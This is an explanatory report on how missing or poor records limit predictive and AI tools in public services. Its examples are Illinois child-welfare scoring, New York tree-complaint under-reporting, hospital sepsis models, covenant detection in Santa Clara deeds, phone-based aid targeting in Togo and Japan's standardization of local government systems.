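Illinois ended its child welfare prediction program in December 2017. Two Florida organizations, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology, had searched the state's electronic case files and given each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100. The $366,000 program was supposed to identify children at risk of death or serious injury. The Chicago Tribune quoted Beverly Walker, the head of the state's child welfare agency, as saying the program "didn't seem to be predicting much".

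Illinois's child abuse prediction software missed children who later died and overstated the risk to others. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'* reports that the program gave 4,100 children a "90 percent" probability of harm. If that probability had been accurate, about 3,700 of them would have died or been seriously injured within two years.

In its *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, Eckerd Connects stood by its model and said the state had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied. The nonprofit also said that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases, and that the wording on the state's portal had been confusing until it was corrected. It recommended that experienced reviewers, rather than front-line caseworkers, use the scores.

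There are at least two other explanations. Eckerd developed the tool in Hillsborough County, Florida, according to The Chronicle of Social Change, so it might not have fit Illinois. The outcome it predicts is also very rare, which would produce many false alarms even with perfect data.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 children reported to the hotline later dies or is seriously injured. A good model might catch 80% of these children and wrongly flag only 5% of the others. Among 100,000 children, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged children would die or be seriously injured, and caseworkers would soon learn to ignore the flags.

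We can't tell how much each of these problems contributed, because neither side seems to have published a test of the model or a count of the errors in the files. Eckerd had a reason to blame the data, and the agency had a reason to blame the model. The evidence that bad records were to blame is mostly a vendor's statement, though the case is often told as a warning about them.

The state's planned response shows that "better records" can mean better-linked records or more records. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency wanted to change how it indexed and linked investigations. This could reduce false negatives, for example when a child's earlier cases are filed under a different spelling of her name. The agency was also considering a change in the law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations. Some of those allegations are true, so the extra records might help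 identify a few more children at risk. They would also leave cleared families with a file that raises their scores, as in Allegheny.

Other states have tried such tools, and some have abandoned them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites a 2021 ACLU survey that found 26 states had considered predictive analytics for child welfare. A year later, WNYC reported that at least 11 were using it. California dropped its project in early 2022 after concluding that the algorithm overlooked real safety threats and could worsen racial bias, according to NCCPR (2022), an advocacy group that opposes such tools.

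These counts are too old to show how many states use the tools in 2026. The Allegheny tool seems to have stayed in use despite criticism. Fortune (2023) carried a report that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities, and the county later declined to discuss the inquiry's status. *AI Mismatches* still described the tool as in use in 2025, and Rittenhouse and colleagues published a journal version of their defense of it in 2026.

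### Finding the trees that nobody reported

Records can also be missing because nobody told the government about a problem. New York's 311 system receives over 3 million complaints and requests a year, which city agencies use to decide which potholes to inspect this week and which streets to resurface later. If Queens sends in few reports of dangerous trees, it may have few dangerous trees, or its residents may be slower to report them. A model trained on these reports to predict where trees need work would also have difficulty distinguishing the two cases.

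Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two explanations without knowing how many trees were dangerous. They used duplicate reports, which agencies often log so that they don't send two crews to the same tree. Their method works as follows:

1. The first report shows that the problem exists, and starts the clock.
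2. The researchers count any later reports about the same problem until the city inspects it or works on it, or until a fixed period, such as 100 days, has passed.
3. They divide the number of later reports by the number of days they counted.

In symbols, the reporting rate λ is:

λ = later reports / days counted

If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate λ (a *Poisson process*), the average delay before the first report is 1/λ. The count used to estimate λ has to leave out the first report, because every problem on the city's list has at least one, and including it would make residents seem quicker to report than they are.

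In a hypothetical city, two neighborhoods each have 100 dangerous trees on the city's list. The city takes four days to inspect each tree, for a total of 400 days per neighborhood. Residents of the first neighborhood send 200 later reports about these trees, or 0.5 per tree per day, which implies an average reporting delay of two days. Residents of the second send 100, or 0.25 per tree per day, which implies an average delay of four days.

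If an unreported problem disappears after four days because a neighbor clears the branch, the share of problems that residents report is 1 − e^(−4λ), where λ is the average number of reports per problem per day. That share is about 86% in the first neighborhood and 63% in the second. The first therefore had about 116 dangerous trees and the second about 158, although the city's list shows 100 in each. Liu and colleagues prove that this difference can't be recovered from the reports if the duplicates are thrown away.

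### What the New York audit found

The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. Their full model also takes into account the type of problem, the size and condition of the tree, and the risk rating that an inspector gave it. These are its estimates of the average delay before someone reports a problem with an average-sized tree:

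| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Differences between smaller areas were larger. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of residents of Queens. Reporting rates were higher in areas with more people per square mile, more college graduates, higher incomes and a larger white population. Each link was fairly small on its own. For example, a typical difference in the white share of the population went with a 5.8% higher reporting rate. An analysis of more than 900,000 requests in Chicago also found large differences between neighborhoods, although some of the links with demographics differed.

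Both slow reporting by residents and slow responses by the city caused delays. For the most dangerous trees, repairs took about 2 days from the start of the problem in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such trees quickly, but the city took a long time to deal with them. The researchers estimate that much faster inspections and repairs would bring the slower boroughs close to Brooklyn's total time, but matching Manhattan would also require residents to report problems sooner.

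The researchers used Tropical Storm Isaias to check their estimates. It hit the city on August 4, 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on an average day. Since most of the damage happened at a known time, they could compare the actual delays with the ones their model predicted. When they averaged the incidents within each of 30 groups, the correlation between the two was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. For individual incidents, it was only 0.20. The method is good enough to compare neighborhoods, but it is a poor guide to how long a particular tree has been dangerous.

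The method has other limits. The model estimates that about two-thirds of incidents could only ever produce one report, so its estimates of reporting delays come mostly from the remaining third. In New York, the city marked duplicates only among the 63% of requests it inspected. The researchers argue that this makes little difference, and the Chicago data don't have the problem. The approach also works only for public problems that strangers notice separately. It doesn't easily handle bed bugs in an apartment building, where neighbors are likely to talk to each other.

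One of the three researchers worked for the parks department, which supplied some of the data. This probably didn't bias the results in the department's favor, since they show how slowly it dealt with dangerous trees in the Bronx.

A better database would not fix this error, because it comes from reports that nobody made. New York could inspect more trees in areas that report slowly, or give priority to the tree that has probably been dangerous for longest instead of the one reported first. The parks department was considering such changes. All of them depend on the city having logged duplicate reports, which it needed to find out what its records missed.

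### Which hospitals test their models

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate which patients are likely to get worse, return after discharge or miss an appointment. Nearly all US hospitals have electronic records, so a lack of them can't explain much of why some hospitals use these models and others don't.

In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of hospitals. The survey had a 58% response rate, and the analysis included 2,425 hospitals, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. About 65% used AI or predictive models in their electronic records system, and 61% of those had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. Fewer than half had tested for bias, McDill (2025) reports in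 *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. By these figures, about a quarter of all the hospitals were using models they had not tested for accuracy on their own data.

Hospitals that tested their models tended to have higher profit margins, belong to a larger system or have built the models themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all. Nong's team suggests that hospitals may skip testing because of cost, a lack of technical staff or a belief that it isn't required.

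The gaps were still large in the 2024 round of the survey. About 50% of *critical access hospitals*, which are very small and mostly remote, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. The figure was 37% for independent hospitals and 86% for those in a system. Among hospitals that used models, 41% of independent ones reported testing them for accuracy, compared with 76% of those in a system.

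Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed the 2025 round, with 2,203 hospitals. By then 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. The researchers ran regressions to separate the influences on use:

| Hospital characteristic | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belongs to a system | +24 points | +16 points |
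| Uses records software from Epic, the market leader | +21 points | +20 points |
| Large, compared with small | +14 points | +9 points |
| Among the top fifth by operating margin | +13 points | +11 points |
| In one of the most deprived areas | −6 points | −6 points |
| Critical access hospital | −8 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Urban | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Rural location made no clear difference once the other factors were held constant, which suggests that rural hospitals lag mainly because they are small, independent and short of money. This supports the view that resources limit AI use more than records do. The large effect of the software vendor suggests that another part of data infrastructure also matters. Hospitals with Epic may use more AI because its models come with the system and already connect to the records, which leaves staff less to set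 up.

Richwine and colleagues think the critical access result may show the divide narrowing, since generative tools depend less on structured data. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gap between −8 and −3 could be due to chance, and they found that the factors influencing use of the two kinds of AI mostly didn't differ significantly. The survey also counts a hospital as a user if it has any such tool, even one it rarely uses.

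### When a hospital model moves

Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to many others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies that tested these models on a total of over 2.3 million patients at other hospitals. As in Flint, the measure is AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

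| What the model predicts | Reported by Epic | Outside tests combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The model's performance varied widely between hospitals, which the averages don't show. In one study of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's scores ranged from 0.54, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.72. A hospital that relied on Epic's figure would not have known how well the model worked there without testing it. Some of the outside tests covered only unusual groups, such as cancer patients, so part of the drop may come from harder cases.

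Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the old model in all four. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

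The new model still performed differently at each site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more cases. Even at the right threshold, only 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan and 26% of those flagged at Oregon Health & Science University had sepsis.

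The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out sepsis cases that began in that hour with no count available. The published accuracy figures therefore don't cover these cases, which made up 10% of cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital with a slow laboratory could lose many early warnings, however good the model is.

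The new model did better at the systems with community or safety-net hospitals than at the two academic centers, whose patients were sicker and often developed sepsis later in their stay. This goes against the expectation that an imported model will do worst in poorer places. But every site had enough data and staff to adjust the model, and Wong and colleagues can't say how it performs without adjustment.

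Hospital models are the clearest example here of how better local records would reduce errors, because a hospital can use those records to adjust the model and choose a sensible alert level. But a small hospital may have too few cases to measure the model's accuracy precisely. About 3.3% of the visits in the study involved sepsis, so a small hospital that tested the model on 1,000 visits would have about 33 cases. If the model caught 60% of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 43% to 77%. At the largest site in the study, with 1,850 cases, the range was 58% to 62%.

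### Why the worst-recorded places get the fewest audits

To audit a system, researchers need a list of the cases it handled, including those in which nothing happened, a record of how those cases turned out, a way to link the two, and somebody with the time and authority to share the data. A place that has all of this already has good records. Allegheny's data warehouse made its tool unusually easy to study, and New York's duplicate logs made it possible to estimate reporting delays. Many of the outside tests of Epic's models were done at large academic centers such as Michigan, Yale and Duke. In Illinois, where the files may have been bad, an agency and its vendor ended up in a dispute instead.

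Liu and colleagues could study only agencies that published information on duplicates, a limit they acknowledge. Eiermann writes in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that most research on how risk scores change officials' decisions covers a single jurisdiction and comes from criminal justice, so it is unclear whether the findings apply elsewhere.

Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, screened about 2,600 studies published since 2010 and found only 26 on AI, or the data systems behind it, in rural US health care. Fourteen of these covered predictive models, and only one tested a model somewhere other than where it was built. Half of the 26 studies listed a lack of reliable data as a limitation, and eight listed a lack of data science expertise.

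The count of 26 studies in 15 years leaves out unpublished hospital tests and any study after April 2025. It also can't show whether rural hospitals lack audits because of their records or because they have no university nearby. Either way, 26 studies is very few for the roughly 43 million people who live in rural US counties.

Published error rates from well-recorded places are a poor estimate of errors elsewhere, and we don't know whether they are too low or too high. The rural studies that found a significant difference between rural and urban patients found that models worked better for urban ones. This is some evidence that AI does worse in places nobody has studied, but the new sepsis model is a counterexample.

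In 2025, critical access hospitals were about as likely as comparable hospitals to use generative AI, but none of the 26 rural studies had examined it. Poorly recorded places may have fewer AI systems to audit, which would make the lack of audits less worrying, but this argument was stronger when most AI was predictive.

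## Trials of ways around missing records

A place with poor records might still benefit from AI if software could read its old paper records, if other data could replace the missing ones, or if the place could share a system with its neighbors. Trials of each approach have had some success, usually with a lot of outside help.

### Searching Santa Clara County's deeds

Many old US property deeds contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that courts could not enforce them, and in 2021 California ordered all 58 of its counties to find and redact them. Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, has more than 24 million property records, totaling 84 million pages. In late 2022 two employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants. At a minute a page, one person reading without a break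 would need nearly 160 years to finish the whole collection.

Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, describe how Stanford University's RegLab and the county used AI to search 5.2 million pages from before 1980. Their system works like this:

1. Text-recognition software turns each scanned page into text.
2. A language model decides whether the text contains a covenant and copies out the clause.
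3. The software marks the clause on the image of the page.
4. Another model picks out clues to the property's location, and the software looks them up in the county surveyor's records.
5. County staff check the page, and a county lawyer decides whether to approve the redaction. The county keeps the original as well.

People labeled 3,801 pages from Santa Clara and several other US counties, marking any covenants. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, on 80% of these pages and used most of the rest as a test:

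| Method | Share of covenants found | Share of flagged pages that had a covenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, given two examples | 96.1% | 92.6% |
| Mistral 7B with extra training | 99.4% | 100% |

About 70% of the test pages had a covenant, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the county's pages. The model flagged none of the roughly 220 test pages without a covenant, but with so few pages its true rate of false alarms could still have been 1%. Across the full collection of 5.2 million pages, that would mean about 52,000 false alarms, compared with only about 7,500 real covenants. The researchers therefore also checked 200 pages that the model had flagged in the full collection, and found only two mistakes.

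It is harder to tell how many covenants the model missed. The labeled pages came largely from searches for words such as "Caucasian", so the test probably includes few covenants with unusual wording, and the model may find fewer than 99.4% of covenants overall.

The model also flagged "fair housing" clauses in some deeds from the 1960s and 1970s as racial covenants. These clauses banned racial discrimination, but the model's training data contained nothing like them. The researchers removed most of these errors by ignoring pages on which the model was less than 75% confident. They found the problem by checking the results by hand, which a county that downloaded the model might not do.

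The project also produced information the county didn't have in usable form. The old deeds had no field for a present-day address or parcel number, but many named a subdivision map and the book and page where the county had recorded it. The researchers matched these to the surveyor's list of maps and located 79% of the deeds with covenants to within a few blocks. They checked 50 of the locations and found no errors. They estimated that covenants covered one in four properties in the county in 1950. These results depended on the surveyor's office having kept and indexed its maps.

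### Who pays for scanning and checking

Surani and colleagues report that the model processed the 5.2 million pages in six days for $258. They estimate that reading the pages by hand would have taken 86,667 hours and cost $1.4 million. Los Angeles County is paying a private firm $8 million over seven years to find its covenants.

The $258 doesn't cover most of the work. Text recognition took nine days on four specialized chips, so the six days can't include it. A vendor had scanned the county's microfiche more than a decade earlier, and the poor scans needed a lot of cleanup. University researchers built the system, and lawyers have to review every covenant before the county redacts it. The lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 when the paper came out.

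Access to the records was also a problem. California law makes counties charge for copies of deeds, and buying these pages might have cost over $13 million. The county instead signed a data-sharing agreement with Stanford.

The law sets aside $2 of the recording fee on certain documents to pay for the search. In Santa Clara this would fund up to three jobs if the county spent none of it on legal review, digitization or software. A county that records a tenth as many documents could fund less than a third of one job. It would have fewer old deeds to search, but setting up the software probably takes about as much effort in a small county as in a large one.

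RegLab has released its model for other counties to use, which helps those that already have scans. If Lock Haven, the Pennsylvania city with a staff of three, had 75,000 pages of old permits, a model could read them for less than $4 at Santa Clara's cost per page. But scanning and filing them at a minute a page would take one employee 1,250 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work.

Checking would also take longer for permits than for covenants. Santa Clara's staff only had to check the few pages the model flagged. To build a searchable permit database, a city needs the address, date and type of work from every permit, so an error on any page matters. The city could check a random sample to estimate the error rate, but most of the errors would stay in the database.

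### How well AI reads handwriting

The Santa Clara team left out deeds from before 1902 because they were handwritten and no available tool could read them well. General-purpose models have improved since that work in 2024, and some commentators now call text recognition solved. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested this claim on 453 document images, 63% of them handwritten, in 29 languages. All three researchers work for Teklia, a Paris company that specializes in reading historical documents, so they have some interest in finding the problem unsolved.

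Their measure is the character error rate:

error rate = (wrong characters + missing characters + added characters) / characters in the correct text

It can exceed 100% if a model invents a lot of text. These are the results for three leading models of late 2025:

| Documents | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern English handwriting | 4.0% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
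| Handwritten English documents from a University of Iowa project | 4.3% | 3.6% | 12.9% |
| French parish and civil records, 1600–1800 | 10.2% | 13.0% | 36.9% |
| German administrative records, 1470–1805 | 56.3% | 48.8% | 72.8% |
| All handwritten documents in the test | 28.5% | 31.2% | 59.5% |

US towns mostly need to read English from the past 150 years, so the first two rows are the most relevant to them. The best models do quite well on those rows, and the newer models that all three companies have since released probably do better. But each of the first four rows is based on only 10 or 20 images. Across all the test's English pages, some of which are very long and difficult, Gemini's error rate was 17.3% and Claude's was 57.4%. A town would have to try a model on its own files to know what error rate to expect.

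An error rate of 4% also does more harm in some records than in others. The covenant model could recognize a clause in which the scanning software had turned "Caucasian" into "Caucian", because the surrounding words made the meaning clear. A parcel number has no surrounding words to help correct it. If a model misreads 4% of characters and the errors are independent, it will get every digit of a ten-digit number right only 66% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on bad pages, so the real figure could be higher, but numbers still need more checking than sentences do.

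Invented text is worse than garbled text because it looks right. Boillet and colleagues checked five documents for it and found none from Gemini or Claude, but GPT-5.1 produced some in one document. Five documents are too few to estimate how often this happens.

A town may not need the most expensive model. *CHURRO*, a 2025 paper, presents a small free model trained on nearly 100,000 historical pages. It reports that the model's transcriptions of handwritten pages scored 70.1% for similarity to the correct text, 6.5 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and that the model was 15.5 times more cost-effective. Boillet and colleagues later ranked the model third of 16 systems, behind Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, though it had an advantage because much of their test resembled its training data. Running such a model still takes technical skills, which small places often lack.

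Even a perfect transcription preserves the mistakes in the original. In Flint, a quarter of the homes that the city's records listed as having copper water service lines turned out to have something else. A database made from such records would be easier to search but no more accurate, and staff might trust it more than they trusted the cards.

### Cash aid in Togo

Poor countries often have no list of who is poor. When COVID-19 reached Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, the government wanted to send cash to people who had lost work. It had no registry of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. But a recent voter roll listed people's occupations, so the government began by sending mobile payments to informal workers in and around the capital.

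For the next phase, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach poor people in the countryside. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method the researchers designed. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to identify the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed 8,915 mobile phone users about their households and trained a model to predict poverty from how people used their phones. The model scored the other users, and the program paid those with the lowest scores.

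There was only enough money for 29% of the people in these cantons. The researchers therefore asked how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss. They also simulated a national program, using an earlier household survey:

| Method | Poor people missed, rural program | Poor people missed, simulated national program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal occupations, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
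| Choosing at random | 70% | 71% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Index of household possessions* | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty score* | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test* | no data | 37% |

\* Needs a registry, which Togo didn't have.

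A *proxy means test* estimates a household's poverty from facts that are easy to check, such as its possessions and housing quality. Each method in the table selects exactly as many people as there are poor people, so for every poor person it misses, a better-off person gets the money.

In the rural program, the phone method beat every option the government could have used, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. It did eight points better than choosing the poorest prefectures. In the national simulation, paying everyone in the poorest occupational group, farm workers, did slightly better than machine learning, and the voter roll already listed occupations. A registry would have done better still, though the researchers think its 37% figure is too optimistic because real proxy means tests become less accurate as they age.

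The rural results are also somewhat uncertain because the phone survey couldn't measure what households consumed. The researchers instead used a proxy means test to decide who was truly poor, but it explains only about 48% of the differences in consumption.

The phone method needs fresh data too. When the researchers used a model or phone records about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were truly poor fell by 10% to 14%. That loss is nearly as large as the method's gain over choosing recipients by area. A government that can't afford regular surveys would lose much of the benefit within two years.

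### Who the phone data missed

The 53% figure covers only phone users. In 2018–19, only half of rural people owned a phone (71% of men and 33% of women). But 77% of rural households had one, so more people could borrow a phone, and several people could register through the same phone if each had their own SIM card.

Other requirements also excluded people. Only about 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. About 27% of the registrations didn't match any phone history, probably because people had new or rarely used SIM cards, so the model had no data to score.

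The formula for the share of people reached combines these figures. Out of 100 poor voters in an eligible canton, about 40 would try to register, 29 of those would succeed, 21 of those would have a phone history, and the model would pick 10 of those. This assumes that the poor were like everyone else at each step and that the steps are independent. The researchers point out that the exclusions overlap, so the true number may be higher. Even with a perfect model, though, the program would have missed most poor people.

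The researchers also checked whether the method treated groups fairly, and found that it wasn't systematically more likely to exclude women by mistake. But they could check this only for households with a phone history, so the test didn't account for the gap in phone ownership between rural men and women. Many audits similarly leave out people who have no files.

### Satellite maps and the rural poor

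Satellites photograph everyone's roof, so satellite maps don't leave out people without phones, but they have other errors. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) trained models on images and surveys from ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Peru and the United States. They tested each model on areas left out of its training data.

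Across whole countries, the correlation between the predicted and true wealth rankings of areas was 0.71 to 0.83. It fell to between 0.51 and 0.74 among urban areas alone, and to between 0.40 and 0.82 among rural ones. Much of the apparent accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from countryside, which a government already knows how to do. A simulated aid program for the poorest fifth of areas correctly identified 54% to 71% of them nationally, but in some countries as few as 38% of the poorest rural areas.

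The models tended to predict values too close to the average, which made poor rural areas look richer than they were. In eight of the ten countries, rural areas got 1 to 5 percentage points less aid than they would have under the survey data. But the models also treated built-up land as a sign of wealth, so they underestimated poverty in cities. This second error was larger than the first in the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas got 2 to 3 percentage points too much aid.

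The researchers tried correcting the predictions separately for urban and rural areas. This often worked with official labels of which areas were urban, but mostly didn't help with labels predicted from the satellite images. So making up for missing poverty records this way requires another reliable record, of which areas are urban. Correcting the averages also made things worse in the Philippines and the United States, since it addresses only the first error.

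### Later trials with phone records

Togo may have been an unusually good place for the phone method. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same analysis for four countries. The correlation between predicted and surveyed household wealth was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The Afghan survey was the smallest, with 528 people, and covered only rural households in one province, where wealth presumably differs less.

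The models could predict lasting wealth much better than temporary hardship. The correlation for food security was 0.17 at best, and income was essentially unpredictable. This seriously limits their use for emergency aid, which often aims to help people whose situation has suddenly worsened. Accuracy improved quickly as the survey grew to 1,000 to 2,000 people and more slowly after that, so a country needs a decent survey before it can use the method.

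*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in Afghanistan in which combining phone data with survey indicators improved the results. The improvement therefore depended on some conventional records. The study also included a warning about households without phones.

The largest direct comparison, in Bangladesh, tested phone records against a proxy means test and neighbors' rankings of who was poor (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues 2025, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*). The program aimed to give $300 each to the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 listed households. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but it requires surveying every household.

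Phone records are the better choice when a program must screen many households and has little money for each. Suppose surveying a household costs $5 and a country has a million households to screen. The survey would use half of a $10 million budget but only 2.5% of a $200 million one. The smaller program would do more good by accepting the extra errors from phone records and giving the $5 million to households. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programs. Even at 30%, conventional methods would remain better for most programs.

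### Shared services in Michigan

Small governments can also try sharing systems and staff that none of them could afford alone. Van Buren County, in southwest Michigan, has set up the Digital Innovation Collaborative Exchange with neighboring St. Joseph County. According to Van Buren County's *Bringing AI to Mainstreet*, the two share secure data storage, mapping software and other tools. They have started with "micro-tools" that automate small jobs such as changing the address on a tax bill or licensing a dog.

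This is a sensible way to start, because a dog license form produces structured records from the first day. But the county gives no figures for cost, use or time saved, and most of what it describes is ordinary automation, with AI planned for later. It also doesn't say whether the towns within the two counties can use the tools.

The county describes its work as carrying out the recommendations of *Bringing AI to Main Street*, a report from the National Academy of Public Administration, a US nonprofit that advises governments. The report recommends broadband, staff training, and accessible and well-managed data. In a press release, the National Academy of Public Administration (2025) calls it "a study commissioned by Google", which the county doesn't mention. Google sells AI and cloud services to governments.

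The sponsorship doesn't make the advice wrong, and much of it resembles what the OECD and others recommend. Route Fifty's *Municipalities that prepare for AI reap greater benefits, report finds* also quotes useful warnings, including that places may overestimate their readiness. But the headline's claim is a forecast. The report estimates that AI could cut the time for some tasks by 20% to 30%, and the article describes no comparison between places that prepared and places that didn't.

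### Japan's standard systems

Under a 2021 law, all 1,788 of Japan's local governments must move to systems that meet a national standard. Each had customized its own software, so each had to update it separately whenever the law changed, and a good service in one town was hard to copy in another. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *地方公共団体情報システムの標準化・ガバメントクラウドについて* ("On the standardization of local government information systems and the Government Cloud", 2026) lists 20 areas of work to be standardized, including resident registration, taxes, child benefit and long-term care.

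Japan's original plan was to finish standardizing local government information systems by the end of March 2026 and to cut their running costs by at least 30% from the 2018 level, according to Sagamihara City's *地方公共団体情報システムの標準化の概要について* ("Overview of the standardization of local government information systems"). The central government also offers a shared Government Cloud, which it expects to make systems cheaper and more secure.

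The number of systems that officials expected to miss the deadline tripled within a year. The January figure comes from the Cabinet Secretariat's *自治体情報システムの標準化・ガバメントクラウド移行後のシステム運用経費について* ("On running costs after standardization and the move to the Government Cloud", 2025), and the others come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Digital Agency's *特定移行支援システムの該当見込み（概要）* ("Systems expected to need extra time").

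| Date of count | Systems expected to be late | Share of all 34,592 systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 2,989 | 8.6% |
| July 2025 | 3,770 | 10.9% |
| October 2025 | 5,009 | 14.5% |
| December 2025 | 8,956 | 25.9% |

By the end of January 2026, 38% of systems had moved. If the December forecast was right, that left about 12,000 systems, or more than a third of the total, to move in the last two months.

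About 95% of the late systems were late mainly because the vendors were short of staff. Only 417 were late because they ran on mainframes, were custom-built or had a vendor that was leaving the market. This fits the view that a shortage of skilled people limits progress more than old records do, even with a legal deadline and national funding.

Izumo, a city in western Japan, had planned to start using all 20 new systems by January 2026. The vendor delivered late, and tests then showed that the new system couldn't accept part of the city's existing tax data. The city postponed ten areas of work, including taxes and resident registration, to January 2027, according to its *住民情報系システム標準化対応について* ("On the standardization of resident information systems").

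Cities expect costs to rise instead of fall. In a survey by an association of mayors of mid-sized cities, members expected running costs to more than double on average. Fukushima City officials told a government hearing in May 2025 that they expected the cost of 19 systems to rise 3.8-fold, according to Cabinet Secretariat minutes. These forecasts may be high, since they come from cities that want more national funding, but the central government considered the problem serious enough to adopt a package of measures against it.

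One supplier told the Cabinet Secretariat that it charged more because it had to change its software to meet about 30% of the standard's requirements and set up a new team to run systems on the Government Cloud. It also said that some optional extras had become compulsory, so it added them to the basic price. A small town may therefore be paying for features that only large cities wanted.

Small places may do worse than average in other ways too. Osaka Prefecture's *地方公共団体情報システム標準化の推進に向けた支援強化について（要望）*, a request for more national support, calls the financial burden especially serious for small municipalities. Government trials also suggested that costs could rise for municipalities that already shared a cloud system, which was a cheap way to pool their resources.

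According to a March 2026 update from the Cabinet Secretariat, the government's measures include a specialist team to help local governments examine vendors' quotes, because many said they couldn't do this well themselves. A town that can't tell whether a quote is reasonable would also struggle to judge a vendor's claims about AI.

Standard systems could eventually help small towns use AI, since a vendor could build one tool for many towns instead of adapting it to each. There is no evidence yet on whether this happens. Nearly half of ordinary municipalities had adopted generative AI by October 2025, before most systems had moved to the standard, so the spread of drafting tools didn't depend on standardization. Predictive tools and automated matching would be a better test of whether standardization helps.

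### Facts that nobody recorded

The claim that newer AI removes the need for good records is strongest for information that is already on paper. Reading typed pages now costs very little, and current AI may well be able to read the handwritten deeds that the Santa Clara team could not read in 2024. The remaining obstacles for these records are mostly scanning them, checking the results and finding someone to do that work.

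AI can also combine old records into new ones, as it did when it located the Santa Clara deeds. This only works if the old records exist and somebody has indexed at least some of them.

AI can do much less about facts that nobody ever wrote down, such as what an undocumented water pipe is made of or how many hours a self-employed driver works. A model can estimate them, but it has to learn from cases where someone found out the answer. Flint had to dig up pipes to see what they were made of. Togo's rural program needed 8,915 phone interviews of about 40 minutes each, or nearly 6,000 hours in total. Only 35% of the people whose numbers the researchers drew completed one. AI might now conduct such interviews more cheaply, but people without phones would still be missing.

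Estimates also need more care than transcriptions. A clerk who doubts a transcribed date can check the scan, but a poverty score has no original to check. If the model wrongly scores a family as well off, the family can get the error corrected only if the program allows appeals and someone checks the family's circumstances.

New tools could help towns keep better records from now on, for example by turning a photo of a document into a structured entry. This would help with current cases fairly soon. Predicting outcomes would take longer, because a town would first need to know how enough of those cases turned out.
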